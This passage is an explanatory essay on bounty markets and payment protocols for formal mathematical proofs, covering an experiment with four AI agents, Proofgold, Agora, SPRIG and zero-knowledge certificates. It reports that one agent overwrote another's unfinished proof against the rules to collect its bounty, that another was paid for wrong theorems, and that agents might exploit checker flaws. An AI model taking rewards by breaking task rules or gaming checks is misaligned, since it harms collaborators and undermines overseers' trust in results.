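An agent that collects its own bounty only gets its tokens back, so just 114 tokens paid for someone else's work. More of the cooperation happened without payment. Alice earned 100 tokens for proving that the fundamental group (which describes the loops in a space) really is a group, and the proof used eleven minor theorems that Bob had stated and proved without a bounty.

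Some prices were badly wrong. Munkres proves his theorems but usually not his exercises, so the pricing agent had little to base its exercise prices on. Charlie wrote 800 lines for an exercise that paid 10 tokens, while Alice earned 150 tokens for a theorem whose proof took 705 lines. The organizers responded by telling the agents to avoid exercises where possible. That saved the agents from unprofitable work, but a poster who wanted the exercises solved would have had to raise the price.

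The locks also failed to protect some unfinished work. Bob had written 3,716 lines of a proof and was close to finishing, but had not locked the theorem because all ten of his locks were in use. Alice replaced his proof with a complete one and collected the bounty, despite a rule against modifying other agents' partial proofs. The limit of ten prevents an agent from reserving everything, but it also means that some work can't be locked. The theft was possible because all four agents worked in a shared file. A prover who keeps unfinished work private avoids this risk, but then nobody else can build on that work.

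Charlie was also paid for wrong theorems after checking them with the wrong version of Megalodon. The organizers had to reset Charlie's balance by hand. The agents ran the enforcement scripts on their own copies of the project, and the first version of those scripts missed some violations. The organizers later wrote a stricter script and changed Megalodon so that it would not mark a proof as complete if the proof relied on an unfinished one.

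Even the frozen statements contained a serious mistake. The pricing agent had defined cosine and sine as a pair of continuous functions that start at 1 and 0, have squares that add up to 1, and obey the usual formulas for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). But cos(kx) and sin(kx) meet these conditions for any k. With k = 0, cosine is always 1 and sine is always 0. Because the definition doesn't specify which of these pairs it picks, nobody could prove that the point (cos x, sin x) ever moves around the unit circle.

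Brown and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the agents' most important failure. The agents never proved that the fundamental group of the circle is the group of integers, which roughly means that a loop on a circle is determined by how many times it goes round. Their proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, one of the best-known results in the book, depends on this result and so remained incomplete. Freezing the statements protected the bounties from cheating, but it also prevented the agents from repairing the faulty definition, although they could have written a correct one under a new name.

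The experiment shows that agents can work under these rules for almost three days and produce a lot of valid proofs. It doesn't show that the bounties helped, because the organizers ran it once and had no comparison group. Four agents might have done just as well with a shared file and no bounties, or with a chapter assigned to each. The experiment also provides little evidence about how companies would behave, since the agents pursued tokens only because their instructions told them to.

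Brown and colleagues compare the result with an earlier project in which one agent formalized the general topology in the same textbook. That agent averaged about 7,000 lines a day over 60 days, while the four together wrote 39,000 a day, or just under 10,000 each. They call the comparison rough, and it overstates the effect of the bounties. Urban (2026) reports in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* that the single agent wrote about 130,000 lines for about $100 in its most productive two weeks. That is over 9,000 lines a day, at about half of Agent Hunt's cost per line. So most of the extra speed probably came from having four agents instead of one.

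Line count is a poor measure of progress. The single agent's project had passed 400,000 lines by 19 February and was still unfinished. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how another team covered the same 39 sections in Isabelle with 85,472 lines and no gaps. A fairer test of bounties would give identical teams of agents the same starting file and budget, pay only some of them through a market, repeat this several times, and count the textbook theorems each team proved completely.

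## Paying for lemmas and partial progress

Suppose a theorem carries a $1,000 bounty, and Ada spends three months proving a lemma that makes a proof possible. With the lemma, the last step takes a week. If she publishes it and four equally able provers race her to finish, she can expect $200. If she keeps it to herself, she can take her time over the last step and expect most of the $1,000. If she can't do the last step, the lemma earns her nothing whether or not she publishes it, so she has little reason to write it up.

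The proof of a large theorem consists mostly of such lemmas. *Futarchy for Math* (2025), an essay on theorem markets, gives the example of a project to formalize the prime number theorem in Lean, where most of the work went into lemmas and the lemmas needed to prove them.

People have proposed several ways to pay for lemmas and partial progress but have hardly tried any of them. Two trials used play money. In Brown and colleagues' Agent Hunt experiment, AI agents posted bounties on lemmas for each other, and in 2025 human visitors tried a Lean marketplace called Agora. The developers of Proofgold built and tested a system of bets on proofs but report no outside bettors. No one has built the other designs.

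### Splitting a bounty

Someone who can derive a theorem from two unproved statements can offer part of the theorem's bounty for proofs of those two. *Plausibly Factoring Conjectures* describes a platform for this. A buyer deposits money for a proof of a formal statement. Anyone who can derive it from other statements submits the derivation and posts bounties on the statements missing from the platform's library. The platform checks the derivation and keeps it secret. Once the library contains all the missing statements, the platform pays the original bounty and publishes the derivation.

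The proposal illustrates this with the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spheres. William Thurston showed that it follows from his geometrization conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later proved. If the Poincaré conjecture had carried a $99 bounty, Thurston could have registered his derivation and offered $90 for a proof of geometrization. Perelman would have earned the $90 with his proof, which would also have released the $99 to Thurston, leaving him $9 after paying Perelman.

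The person who splits the bounty takes a risk. Suppose there is $10 for a proof of P and Q together, and Ben offers $3 for P and $4 for Q. If other people prove both, he makes $3. But if someone proves P but Q turns out to be false, Ben has paid $3 and can't collect the $10. Even if P is certain to be proved, he should make this offer only if he thinks Q has a better than even chance of being proved.

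A commenter on the proposal hinted at a worse outcome. Someone who can prove both P and Q could claim the $10 first and then submit the two proofs separately for Ben's $7. The commenter assumed that Ben would have bought the exclusive right to the $10 beforehand. Without that right, anyone who splits a bounty risks losing money.

The original poster is usually in a better position to take this risk, since a proof of P may be useful to them even if Q is false. *Futarchy for Math* proposes that the poster set aside part of the money for the final theorem and spend the rest on intermediate results. Anyone can propose a way to split the theorem, and if there are several proposals, a betting market chooses the one most likely to lead to a proof by the deadline. This choice can matter a lot. For example, the team formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean had to decide which of several known proofs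 would be easiest to formalize. The people who know an approach best are likely to bet on it, which gives them a reason to help it succeed.

The essay doesn't go as far as recommending this. A poster who already has an outline of the proof doesn't need the betting market and can put a bounty on each lemma instead. If the outline fails, the poster will have paid for some useless lemmas, but provers still get paid for what they prove.

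### Trading shares in statements

Splitting a bounty requires someone to announce which lemmas are missing. Alternatively, people could trade shares in statements, which would let two provers combine their work without either knowing the whole plan.

In one such design, a share in a statement pays $1 to a holder who shows the market a proof of it. Shares in `False` are free, because nobody can ever cash them in. A trader can exchange a share in one statement for a share in another by proving the two equivalent. A trader can also exchange one share each in X and Y for one share each in "X or Y" and "X and Y". This leaves the total value unchanged, because both new shares are worth $1 if X and Y are both true, and only the share in "X or Y" is worth $1 if just one of them is.

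Suppose shares in a theorem T cost $0.60. Ada can prove a lemma L, and Ben can prove that L implies T. They can make money as follows:

1. Ada takes a free share in `False`. Her proof of L shows that "not L" is equivalent to `False`, so she exchanges it for a share in "not L".
2. Ben buys that share from her for $0.20 and a share in T for $0.60.
3. He turns the two into a share in "not L or T" and a share in "not L and T".
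4. "Not L or T" is equivalent to "L implies T", which Ben can prove, so he collects $1.

Each of them makes $0.20. Ben doesn't need to know whether L is true, because if it is, T is also true and his share in T is good, and if it isn't, his share in "not L" is good. Someone who wants a proof of T pays for these profits by selling shares in T below $1.

A sponsor who would be equally happy with a proof or a disproof of T risks paying for a trivial proof if it sells shares in both T and "not T". If the two shares together cost $0.99, a trader can buy both, turn them into a share in "T or not T", and collect $1 by proving it. The design avoids this by having the sponsor sell shares in "T has a proof" and "not T has a proof" instead. Neither is the negation of the other, so traders can't combine them this way.

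The main objection is that the sponsor may never see a proof. Ada has to show hers to the market's operator but not to other traders. She can keep selling shares in "not L" as long as anyone thinks L might be false, and publishing the proof would end those sales. For a famous theorem, a prover could instead buy shares in it, publish, and profit as the price rises to $1, but the inventor of the design concedes that secrecy would usually pay better. People might then become almost certain of a theorem from its price alone. The inventor suggests that the operator could publish each proof after 10 or 20 years, but the sponsor would have to wait that long to see what it paid for. *Plausibly Factoring Conjectures* also objects that traders in this market profit from each other's mistakes, which gives them less reason to collaborate openly.

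A more basic problem with a market that subsidizes every statement is that people can profit from proving trivial ones. Mathcoin, a 2018 proposal, set the starting price of a share in any new statement at half of what the share would pay after a proof. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone could post a trivial statement, buy shares in it, prove it immediately and double their money, then repeat this until the public fund was empty. In Ada and Ben's market, money for a lemma has to come from another trader, so nobody can get rich by proving trivial statements.

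### Paying people to question a proof

Carré and colleagues designed a protocol called SPRIG for proofs that are too long to write fully formally. A claimant puts up a stake and posts a list of formal statements that lead to the theorem, without proving the individual steps. A sceptic can pay to question any step. Anyone may then answer, either by giving a complete formal proof of the step or by breaking it into smaller steps and putting up another stake. Each move has a deadline, and the number of rounds is limited. In the last round, the only valid answer is a proof that a machine accepts.

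For example, a claimant might prove in three steps that there are infinitely many primes. First, N! + 1 (where N! is the product of the numbers from 1 to N) is not divisible by any number from 2 to N. Second, there is therefore a prime larger than N. Third, since this works for every N, there are infinitely many primes. A sceptic who doubts the second step pays to question it, and somebody answers that any prime factor of N! + 1 must be larger than N. The sceptic can accept this answer or pay to question it too.

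The money moves according to these rules:

| Outcome | Payment |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a valid answer to a question | The first to do so gets the sceptic's payment |
| Nobody does so in time | The sceptic gets the payment back, and the first sceptic to defeat the claim also gets the claimant's stake |
| An answer is itself defeated | Its stake is divided between the person who asked the question and the sceptic who defeated the answer |
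| The original claim survives | The claimant gets the stake back, plus any bounty on the theorem |

SPRIG pays people for filling in steps of someone else's proof. But the creator of the debate fixes the payments for each level in advance, so a step that takes months could earn no more than one that takes a minute. SPRIG is therefore better suited to checking a proof that somebody has mostly worked out than to finding a missing lemma.

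Carré and colleagues analysed a small version with one claimant, one sceptic and at most two rounds of questions. The claimant knows how likely the proof is to be valid, while the sceptic knows only that half of all proofs are. They proved that for any choice of stakes and payments there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, given beliefs that fit the other's behaviour. It takes one of three forms:

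- The sceptic always questions the claim, and the claimant posts only proofs that seem likely enough to be valid.
- The sceptic questions some claims and lets others through.
- The sceptic never asks anything, so the claimant posts every proof.

In the third case, half of the accepted proofs are wrong. The fact that nobody challenged a proof is therefore little evidence that it is correct, unless a challenge would have been worth the money.

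Large stakes discourage bad proofs, but also some good ones. In the paper's sample values, a question costs 5, a claimant who answers one risks another 5, and having a proof accepted after a question is worth 40 to the claimant. If the initial stake is also 40, the sceptic always asks in equilibrium, and the claimant posts a proof only if it has at least a 45 percent chance of being valid. Over 99 percent of accepted proofs are then valid, but a fifth of valid proofs are never posted because the claimants are not confident enough to risk the stake. Carré and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that makes the sceptic always ask.

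The model leaves out the problem of choosing which step to question. A dishonest claimant could hide one false step among many that look suspicious but for which the claimant has formal proofs ready. If a question costs $5 and defeating the claim earns $40, a sceptic who picks a step at random breaks even when there are nine steps and loses money when there are more. The protocol can limit the length of a proof and give sceptics more time, but a proof with fewer steps leaves more to be proved in each one.

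SPRIG is also less needed than it was in 2021, because once an AI system has written the complete formal proof, there is nothing left to debate.

### Betting that a proof will appear

In *Payment Channels with Proofs*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2025) propose that someone who wants a proof should bet against getting one. Suppose Ada bets 50 bars, Proofgold's currency, that nobody will publish a proof of P by a deadline, and Ben bets 10 bars that somebody will. If a proof appears in time, Ben takes all 60 bars, a profit of 50. Otherwise Ada takes them, and her profit of 10 bars compensates her for waiting.

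Ben breaks even if the chance of a proof is 10 in 60, so his bet implies a probability of one in six. If Carla then offers to bet 50 bars, Ada will prefer her to Ben, and the implied probability rises to one half. Someone who already has a proof can safely bet even more, which pushes the implied probability towards 1. A single bet is a poor forecast, because Ada wants the proof and may accept odds she considers bad. Competition between people like Ben and Carla should make the forecast more accurate.

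Ben wins the bet even if someone else finds the proof. This seems unfair to the prover, but it lets people earn money from partial progress. Suppose Ben has proved a useful lemma but can't finish proving P. He can bet 10 bars on P while the implied probability is one in six, and then publish the lemma. If other people now think P has an even chance, his side of the bet is worth 30 bars, and he can sell it for a profit of 20. Nobody has to decide how much his lemma contributed. Carré and colleagues suggest the same strategy for people who have a good idea for a proof but don't know how to formalize it.

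For this to work, Ben needs money to bet with and someone willing to bet against him. A sponsor like Ada can do that for a theorem she cares about, but there may be nobody willing to do it for an obscure lemma. The odds may also move before Ben has bet much, if other traders guess why he is suddenly betting on P.

Bets also create new reasons for secrecy. If Ada finds a proof herself, she can keep quiet until the deadline and collect Ben's 10 bars. Someone who has privately disproved P can keep betting against it at no risk, as long as the underlying theory is consistent, whereas an ordinary bounty on Proofgold would pay them to publish the disproof. A middleman can take Ben's side of a bet with Ada and Ada's side of a bet with Carla. If the middleman finds a proof, they can win both bets by showing it to Ada and hiding it from Carla. Brown and colleagues suggest that Ada could agree to immediately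 publish any proof she receives, but they admit that it is unclear what the middleman should do.

### Agora

In a Lean forum thread on 9 September 2025, Ahuja (2025) announced a demo of *Agora*, a market built around a shared Lean library. Participants could add definitions and theorems, post targets for others to prove, and trade assets whose value depended on how the library developed. For instance, someone who defined a ring could offer money for results about it, and AI agents would make conjectures and prove them. Agora was meant mainly to train such agents, using their profits to measure how useful their mathematics was.

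Jason Rute visited the site, saw nothing there, and asked whether the cash was real. Ahuja replied that it was imaginary and that the only participants so far were human visitors. Rute also warned that an agent might exploit a flaw in Lean, on purpose or by accident. Ahuja agreed that Agora's protection was "very flimsy" apart from its sandbox, and planned to add lean4checker or SafeVerify. Another idea was to pay agents to catch each other cheating.

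Bolton Bailey tried to submit a proof that Lean's editor accepted, but the site rejected it with an unexplained error. After Ahuja made some fixes, Bailey tried again and found that the file and the library each depended on the other, so neither would compile. Bailey reported this on 10 September, and the report was still the last message in the thread on 20 December. Ahuja had promised tools to connect AI agents "in the coming weeks" but had not announced them in the thread.

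Agora therefore provides no evidence about whether a market can pay for lemmas sensibly. Other researchers have continued with the idea. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, by Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, describes preliminary experiments in which market signals coordinate a group of AI provers and the provers' profits and losses determine how the group evolves.

### Who deserves credit for a lemma?

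A poster can put a bounty on a lemma in advance only if somebody knows the lemma will be needed. For an unforeseen lemma, the obvious solution is to wait for the final proof and divide the money among everyone whose work the proof uses.

Lim, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *A Blockchain-Based Approach for Collaborative Formalization of Mathematics and Programs*, show how this might work for a sorting program. One prover reduces the problem to two cases, sorting an empty list and adding a number to a sorted list. An AI tool proves the first case, and other contributors prove the second. A contract then divides the reward, for example by the Shapley value, which is the average of what a contributor adds across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

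Suppose the reward is $900 and one person proves the second case. The proof needs all three contributions, so each contributor gets $300, even though the proof for the empty list is a single line. If two people had separately proved the empty-list case, they would get $75 each and the other two contributors would get $375 each. That seems fairer, but the formula counts only people who submitted a proof, not the many who could easily have done so. People can also earn more by splitting their work. If the person who proved the second case submits it as two lemmas under two names, there are four necessary contributions and that person gets $450.

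Lim and colleagues want a rule under which provers do best by sharing each partial result immediately, and they note that *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) studies this problem. Any such rule has to identify which results a proof used, but provers can hide this in several ways.

The simplest way to avoid citing someone's lemma is to restate it. If Ada publishes a lemma, Ben can prove an equivalent version by almost the same argument and cite his own. *Plausibly Factoring Conjectures* keeps derivations secret because a rival could otherwise replace one of the missing statements with an equivalent one and claim the whole bounty if that version were proved first. A checker can't solve the problem by testing whether two lemmas are equivalent because, as David Jaz Myers observed, any two true statements are equivalent. Once both have proofs, each implies the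 other, even if one is about primes and the other about spheres.

Ben can also copy Ada's argument into his own proof wherever he would have cited her lemma. The kernel will still accept the proof, and her lemma won't appear in any list of the theorems it uses. If he has an AI system rewrite the argument, people may also find the copying hard to spot.

If Ada gets paid for publishing the lemma but still hopes to win the main bounty, she has a reason to make it hard to use. She can state it using needlessly complicated definitions, so that others don't see what it is useful for, and the checker will still accept it.

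Charging for each use runs into the same difficulties. Lim and colleagues would let authors set a fee for using their theorems and tactics, but anyone can avoid the fee by writing a slightly different version. *Plausibly Factoring Conjectures* pays for a lemma only once, however many later proofs rely on it. A commenter suggested passing on a fraction of each bounty to the people who proved the results leading up to it. The proposal itself warns against simple royalties, because almost every proof uses modus ponens (the rule that P and "P implies Q" give Q), and someone might claim a share for it.

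## Exchanging a proof for money between strangers

When a prover and a poster exchange a proof for money, whoever goes first takes a risk. If Ada shows her proof first, the poster can keep it and not pay. If the poster pays first, Ada may send nothing, or a file that the checker rejects. And if she submits the proof in public, Ben can copy it and get his own claim recorded before hers, which is called front-running.

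Cryptographers call the problem between Ada and the poster "fair exchange." In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that two parties who don't trust each other cannot solve it just by exchanging messages. They need a third party, such as a bank, a website, or a network of computers that holds the money and follows fixed rules. Proof bounties make the third party's job unusually easy, because a program can check whether the proof is valid.

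A smart contract can guarantee payment for a valid proof, but it doesn't stop someone else from copying the proof and collecting the money. On the day Fomin announced his marketplace, Bolton Bailey asked whether he would have to trust the computer that puts transactions in order not to replace his account with its own. Fomin agreed that this was a weakness. Anyone who saw a submission on its way to the contract could send the same proof with a higher fee and have it processed first.

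### Commit first, reveal later

In the same thread, Adam Kurkiewicz suggested a remedy based on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint, or to find two files that share one. Ada can therefore publish the hash of her proof now, keep the proof secret, and show later that she already had it.

Suppose the rules say that a commitment expires after seven days and that the earliest valid one wins:

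| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | Ada publishes one hash of three things together: her proof, her payment address and a random number |
| Tuesday | The network adds enough new blocks to make her commitment practically permanent |
| Wednesday | Ada reveals all three, and the contract confirms that they match the hash and that the proof passes |
| Thursday | Ben, who has copied the proof, publishes a commitment of his own, three days too late |
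| Next Monday | Every commitment older than Ada's has expired, so the contract pays her |

The hash has to cover Ada's address as well as the proof and the random number, so that it matches only a claim that pays her. Otherwise, Ben could copy the hash on Monday without knowing the proof and pay a higher fee to have his copy recorded first. When Ada revealed the proof and the number on Wednesday, he could reveal them too, and they would match his earlier commitment.

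The random number stops Ben from testing guesses about what is in the hash. This adds little for a long proof, because anyone who could guess the proof could submit it. It matters more if the hash hides something short, such as a yes-or-no answer.

Ada waits on Tuesday because a blockchain's newest blocks can still change. If she revealed her proof at once, someone with enough influence over the network might replace the block containing her commitment with one containing their own.

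Commitments also need an expiry date. If they never expired, Ada could hold back her proof while the bounty rose, wait until a rival revealed one, and then claim priority. She could also publish a meaningless hash to scare rivals away, since nobody could tell it from the hash of a real proof. Requiring a small deposit, returned only if she reveals a valid proof, would make such bluffs cost money.

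Fomin wondered about encrypting whole submissions instead. Kurkiewicz replied that a hash is cheaper to store on a blockchain and is equally good evidence of authorship.

### Proofgold

Proofgold has used commitments since it began. An anonymous account announced it on 8 June 2020, and much of its code came from Qeditas, an earlier design for a blockchain of formal mathematics that seems never to have launched. The original website became unreachable in December 2021. By then Brown and colleagues had been experimenting with the network for 18 months, and they wrote a faster and more stable client for it.

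Users start by publishing a theory, which is a list of basic constants and axioms. The network identifies each theory by a 256-bit fingerprint of its contents. Users can then publish documents in the theory that define objects, prove theorems and state conjectures. Theories are isolated from each other, so a prover gains nothing by adding a convenient axiom, because that creates a different theory with no bounties in it. If a theory's axioms turn out to be inconsistent, only the bounties in that theory are at risk, but a bug in the checker would endanger the bounties in every theory. The isolation also prevents users from directly using a result from one theory in another.

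When a published document proves a theorem, the network records the publisher's public key as the theorem's owner. Axioms get owners when someone publishes the theory that contains them. A proposition can't get an owner in any other way, so anyone can find out whether it is already known by checking whether it has an owner.

A Proofgold bounty on a proposition is money that only the owner of the proposition, or of its negation, can spend. To claim it, a prover publishes a commitment, waits for the network to confirm it, and then publishes a document with the proof or disproof. The prover then owns the proposition or its negation and can spend the money. Because disproofs count, someone could still claim a bounty on a false statement like Bailey's about π, although the poster would lose the money.

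Blocks are limited to 500 KB to protect the computers running the network, so a longer proof has to be split into lemmas that go into separate blocks. A rival may then read the first lemmas and finish the theorem, which is the risk described in the previous section. Committing to every part before revealing any would reduce this risk.

The other limit is 150 million steps of checking. The program counts its steps and rejects any document that needs more, because even a short proof can require an astronomically long calculation. Each step is small. Replacing the variable x in the expression `r x x`, for example, takes at least five steps, one for each of the three symbols and one for each of the two function applications.

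The size limit has affected submissions. Thibault Gauthier built a tool that uses HOL4, another proof assistant, to search for proofs of Proofgold bounties. HOL4's usual automatic prover typically produced proofs of more than 500 KB, so he had to write a new prover that kept proofs short. For one bounty, the new prover's proof was 16 KB and a handwritten proof was 4 KB.

### Who posted the bounties and who collected them

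Each of the first 5,000 blocks created 50 bars, Proofgold's currency, and placed half of them as a bounty on a statement that a program had generated pseudorandomly. This let newcomers with no bars earn some by proving theorems. Most of the statements had no mathematical interest. One listed complicated conditions on sets but ended in x₁ = x₁, which is always true, so its prover could ignore nearly all of the statement.

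In September 2020, three and a half months after the launch, Brown counted only six resolved statements out of about 2,800 (*Discussion about getting rid of random reward bounties*, 2020). He wrote that if the bounties were meant to attract researchers in automated theorem proving, they had failed so far. Most such researchers he knew thought cryptocurrencies were a joke, a scam or both, and he considered it unrealistic to expect them to make their programs output the kind of proof term Proofgold needs. The random bounties ended that December. Over the next 10,000 blocks, the same share of new bars went into a fund for meaningful conjectures that users chose on a forum. Since then, people have had to place every bounty deliberately.

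By May 2022 provers had resolved 38 percent of the random statements, or about 1,900. Some bounties were easy to collect because the definition of a loop, an algebraic structure, mistakenly omitted the requirement that the identity element belong to the loop. This made a whole class of statements easy to disprove. A developer used the mistake to collect those bounties and moved the money to corrected versions of the statements.

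By April 2025, provers had resolved 2,836 of the 13,142 bounties. About two-thirds of those 2,836 were for the random statements resolved by 2022. Provers also resolved some more serious problems. In July 2021, someone placed a bounty of 750 bars on each of 33 conjectures in category theory, most of them about whether a certain kind of freely generated structure exists. According to Brown and colleagues, provers had collected 14 of these bounties by May 2025, 11 with proofs and three with disproofs.

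This record is evidence that some people will write formal proofs for an obscure currency, but we can learn very little from it about whether anyone wants to buy them. Newly created coins funded the bounties for the first 15,000 blocks, so nobody had to want a theorem enough to pay for it. Proofgold was also hard to use. It required a running Litecoin node and a command-line program with 210 commands, and the web interface that Brown and colleagues described in 2025 came almost five years after the launch. Proofs also have to be in Proofgold's own format, so nobody could use the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to claim the 5,000-bar bounty on it without translating the proof and cutting it into pieces of at most 500 KB. A market that paid dollars for Lean proofs might attract far more interest, or it might show that there is no such interest.

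### Where to run the check

Before money moves, some computer has to run the checker, and other people have to believe the result. There are three main arrangements:

| Where the check runs | Whom or what users have to trust | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| One server, which reports to a contract | The server's operator | The server, once |
| Every computer in the network | The checker and the network's rules | Every computer, for every proof |
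| The prover's own computer, which also produces a cryptographic certificate | The checker, the cryptography and the code that connects them | Mostly the prover |

Fomin's marketplace checks proofs on a server. This is cheap, but the blockchain guarantees only that the money is paid out according to the server's report, so the operator could give the money to a friend by reporting a false success. Fomin said he really disliked this and considered paying many people to run servers and combining their answers, which would make every check more expensive.

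On Proofgold, every computer in the network checks every proof. *How to Use Bitcoin to Incentivize Correct Computations* (Kumaresan and Bentov, 2014) explains why this is wasteful. If a client offers bitcoins for the result of a long calculation, every miner (a computer that maintains Bitcoin's record) has to repeat the calculation to confirm the result before the payment goes through. The miners aren't paid for repeating the worker's calculation. Less work is wasted on theorems, because checking a proof takes much less work than finding it, but the waste grows with the size of the network.

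Kumaresan and Bentov proposed that the worker attach a certificate, a short cryptographic proof that the result is correct. The best certificates at the time were 288 bytes long, and a miner could verify one in 9 milliseconds. Verification needs a key, and a dishonest client could create one that rejects correct work, so the client and worker have to generate the key together.

A certificate for a theorem works in a similar way. The prover runs the checker on a simulated computer, records every step, and condenses the record into a certificate that the checker accepted a proof of the posted theorem. If the certificate is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the proof except that it exists.

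Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first system that lets someone show they have a Lean proof without revealing it. Given 4.5 minutes per theorem, it produced short certificates for 57.9 percent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 percent of those in Mathlib. But zkPi uses a hand-built encoding of Lean's rules that omits several features, including quotient types, which merge equivalent objects.

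Four students at MIT avoided this limitation by running nanoda, the independent Lean kernel, almost unchanged on a simulated computer called SP1. Their report, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, gives these figures for the theorem that n + m = m + n:

| Method | Time to make the certificate | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof directly in Lean | None needed | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
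| nanoda on SP1, long certificate | 2 minutes | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| nanoda on SP1, short zero-knowledge certificate | 16 minutes | 276 ms | 4 KB |
| A much simpler checker written for the purpose | 67 seconds | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |

To make the short certificate, the system first makes the long one and then certifies that the long one passed verification. That extra step takes about 15 minutes for any theorem, and the result is always about 4 KB. The time needed to make the long certificate grows with the proof, and in this case it was about 46,000 times as long as Lean's own check. At that rate, a proof that Lean checks in one second would take 13 hours, and one that Lean checks in a minute would take a month. This is a crude extrapolation from a tiny theorem. The students expect graphics processors or rented machines to help, but long proofs were clearly impractical on their set-up. The simple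 checker, which covers only a fragment of Lean's logic, could not produce a certificate even for the irrationality of √2.

For small theorems, everyone would save time by running Lean directly. Certificates make more sense on a blockchain, where each step of a calculation costs money. In November 2024 Bailey estimated that verifying a certificate on Ethereum would cost about $18.

A certificate can also prevent front-running without a separate commitment. Bailey suggested that the certified program should take the prover's public key as an input and include it in its result. Ben could not then replace Ada's key with his own without making a new certificate, which requires the proof. The students' version would need this change before it could be used for a bounty. It publishes a fingerprint of the input, the theorem and the number of declarations, but no key, so Ben could submit Ada's certificate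 as his own.

The code around the certificate can also have bugs. Klaus and colleagues, who verify parts of such systems, warn that a mistake in any component can silently invalidate every certificate. In 2026 Google announced a more efficient way for future quantum computers to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. It published a zero-knowledge certificate instead of the method, to make the claim verifiable "without providing a roadmap for bad actors" (Google Research, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a certificate for an even better method that it did not have. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) attributes this to memory and logic errors in Google's program. Google fixed them, and its scientific claims still stand.

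A forged certificate would be worse for a bounty than a false proof submitted openly, because the poster can recheck an open proof later and may discover that it is false. If the poster has only a certificate, the prover would have to make a new one with the repaired kernel.

Even honest users can have problems, because the contract has to name the exact program that ran. Devfolio's *Lemma* (2024) describes a weekend prototype of a bounty system with certificates. Two team members accidentally used different compiled versions of the checker, so the system produced invalid certificates.

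### When payment releases the proof

A zero-knowledge certificate shows that Ada has a proof, but the poster usually wants to read or use it. In a zero-knowledge contingent payment, Ada can collect the money only by releasing the proof:

1. Ada encrypts her proof with a secret key. She sends the poster the encrypted file and a hash of the key.
2. She adds a zero-knowledge certificate that the key behind this hash decrypts the file to a valid proof of the theorem.
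3. The poster locks the payment on a blockchain. Ada can take it by publishing a key that matches the hash, and if she doesn't do so by a deadline, the poster gets it back.
4. Ada publishes the key and takes the money. The poster uses the key to decrypt the proof.

The network only has to compare a key with a hash, which even Bitcoin's limited programming language can do. This method doesn't require anyone to trust a website with the proof, unlike Hirai's Proof Market, which kept proofs secret until somebody paid.

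Maxwell (2016) announced the first use of this kind of payment on 26 February 2016, in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment*. Gregory Maxwell and Sean Bowe exchanged 0.1 bitcoin for the solution to a 16×16 sudoku in a live demonstration at a cryptography conference, according to Electric Coin Company's *Science Roundup*.

The certificate system relied on public parameters that someone had to generate from secret random numbers. On the day of the announcement, Sergio Demian Lerner asked whether whoever generated them could extract information from a certificate. Maxwell answered that the secrecy was mathematically complete, with a caveat about the implementation. But in the sudoku protocol the buyer generated the parameters. In 2017 Matteo Campanelli, Rosario Gennaro, Steven Goldfeder and Luca Nizzardo showed that a dishonest buyer could choose them so that the certificate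 leaked part of the solution, and wrote code that let a buyer learn the value of one sudoku cell without paying. They proposed several repairs, but in 2019 Georg Fuchsbauer showed that some were not enough.

One leaked number from a sudoku solution is worth little, but knowing which lemma Ada's proof depends on could be worth most of the bounty to a rival. Parameters that neither side controls prevent this attack.

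Campanelli and colleagues also pointed out that the certificate alone sometimes gives buyers what they want, a problem that no choice of parameters can fix. A company that only needs to know that its program is safe learns this in step 2 and has no reason to continue to step 3. Contingent payment therefore suits posters who need the proof itself, for example to build on it or to learn why the theorem is true. A company that needs only the fact should lock up the money before Ada sends the certificate, and the certificate should release it.

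Contingent payment also assumes that the buyer knows who the seller is, whereas a bounty is open to anyone. Kumaresan and Bentov designed a bounty that an unknown prover can claim while revealing the solution only to the poster. It uses witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that only someone with a solution to a given problem can decrypt it.

In a simple version, the poster locks a signing key in this way, and anyone with a proof can extract the key and use it to transfer the bounty to themselves. The poster then pays without seeing the proof. If the rules also require the claim to contain the proof, every miner can read it, extract the same key and try to take the bounty before the prover does.

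To avoid both outcomes, the poster publishes a scrambled version of the checking program. Each bit of the program's input has two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and the poster puts all the labels under the same lock. Ada opens the lock with her proof, picks the labels that encode it, and publishes them with a signature. The miners run the scrambled program on these labels and see that it accepts, without learning which bits they stand for. The poster knows which bit each label stands for and can read the proof. Ben can copy the labels, but he can't sign a claim without the signing key.

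Kumaresan and Bentov acknowledge that the kind of witness encryption they need rests on a strong assumption and is very inefficient. They also describe a more efficient variant in which the proof becomes public but the prover gets a head start. The signing key is inside a puzzle that takes perhaps 30 minutes to solve, however many computers work on it. Ada can start solving it as soon as she has the proof, but Ben has to wait until she publishes her claim, when it is probably too late to overtake her. This variant still uses witness encryption to keep the puzzle from anyone without a proof.

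### Is any of this necessary?

A university, a foundation or an established company could hold the poster's money, run Comparator on each submission and pay the first prover whose proof passes. It could return a deposit like Bailey's if the statement turned out to be false, and a court could make it pay if it broke its promise.

Fomin chose a blockchain so that provers could be sure nobody would cheat them. Another participant, John Wargo, thought there was probably a cheaper way, though perhaps not one that guaranteed the rules would be followed. But Fomin's design doesn't guarantee that either, since his server decides who has earned the money. Users have to trust him about as much as they would trust an institution, and they also have to trust the contract's code. Bailey's emergency plan adds more people to trust, because control of the funds would pass to an account that several people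 manage jointly if someone proved `False` while payouts were on hold.

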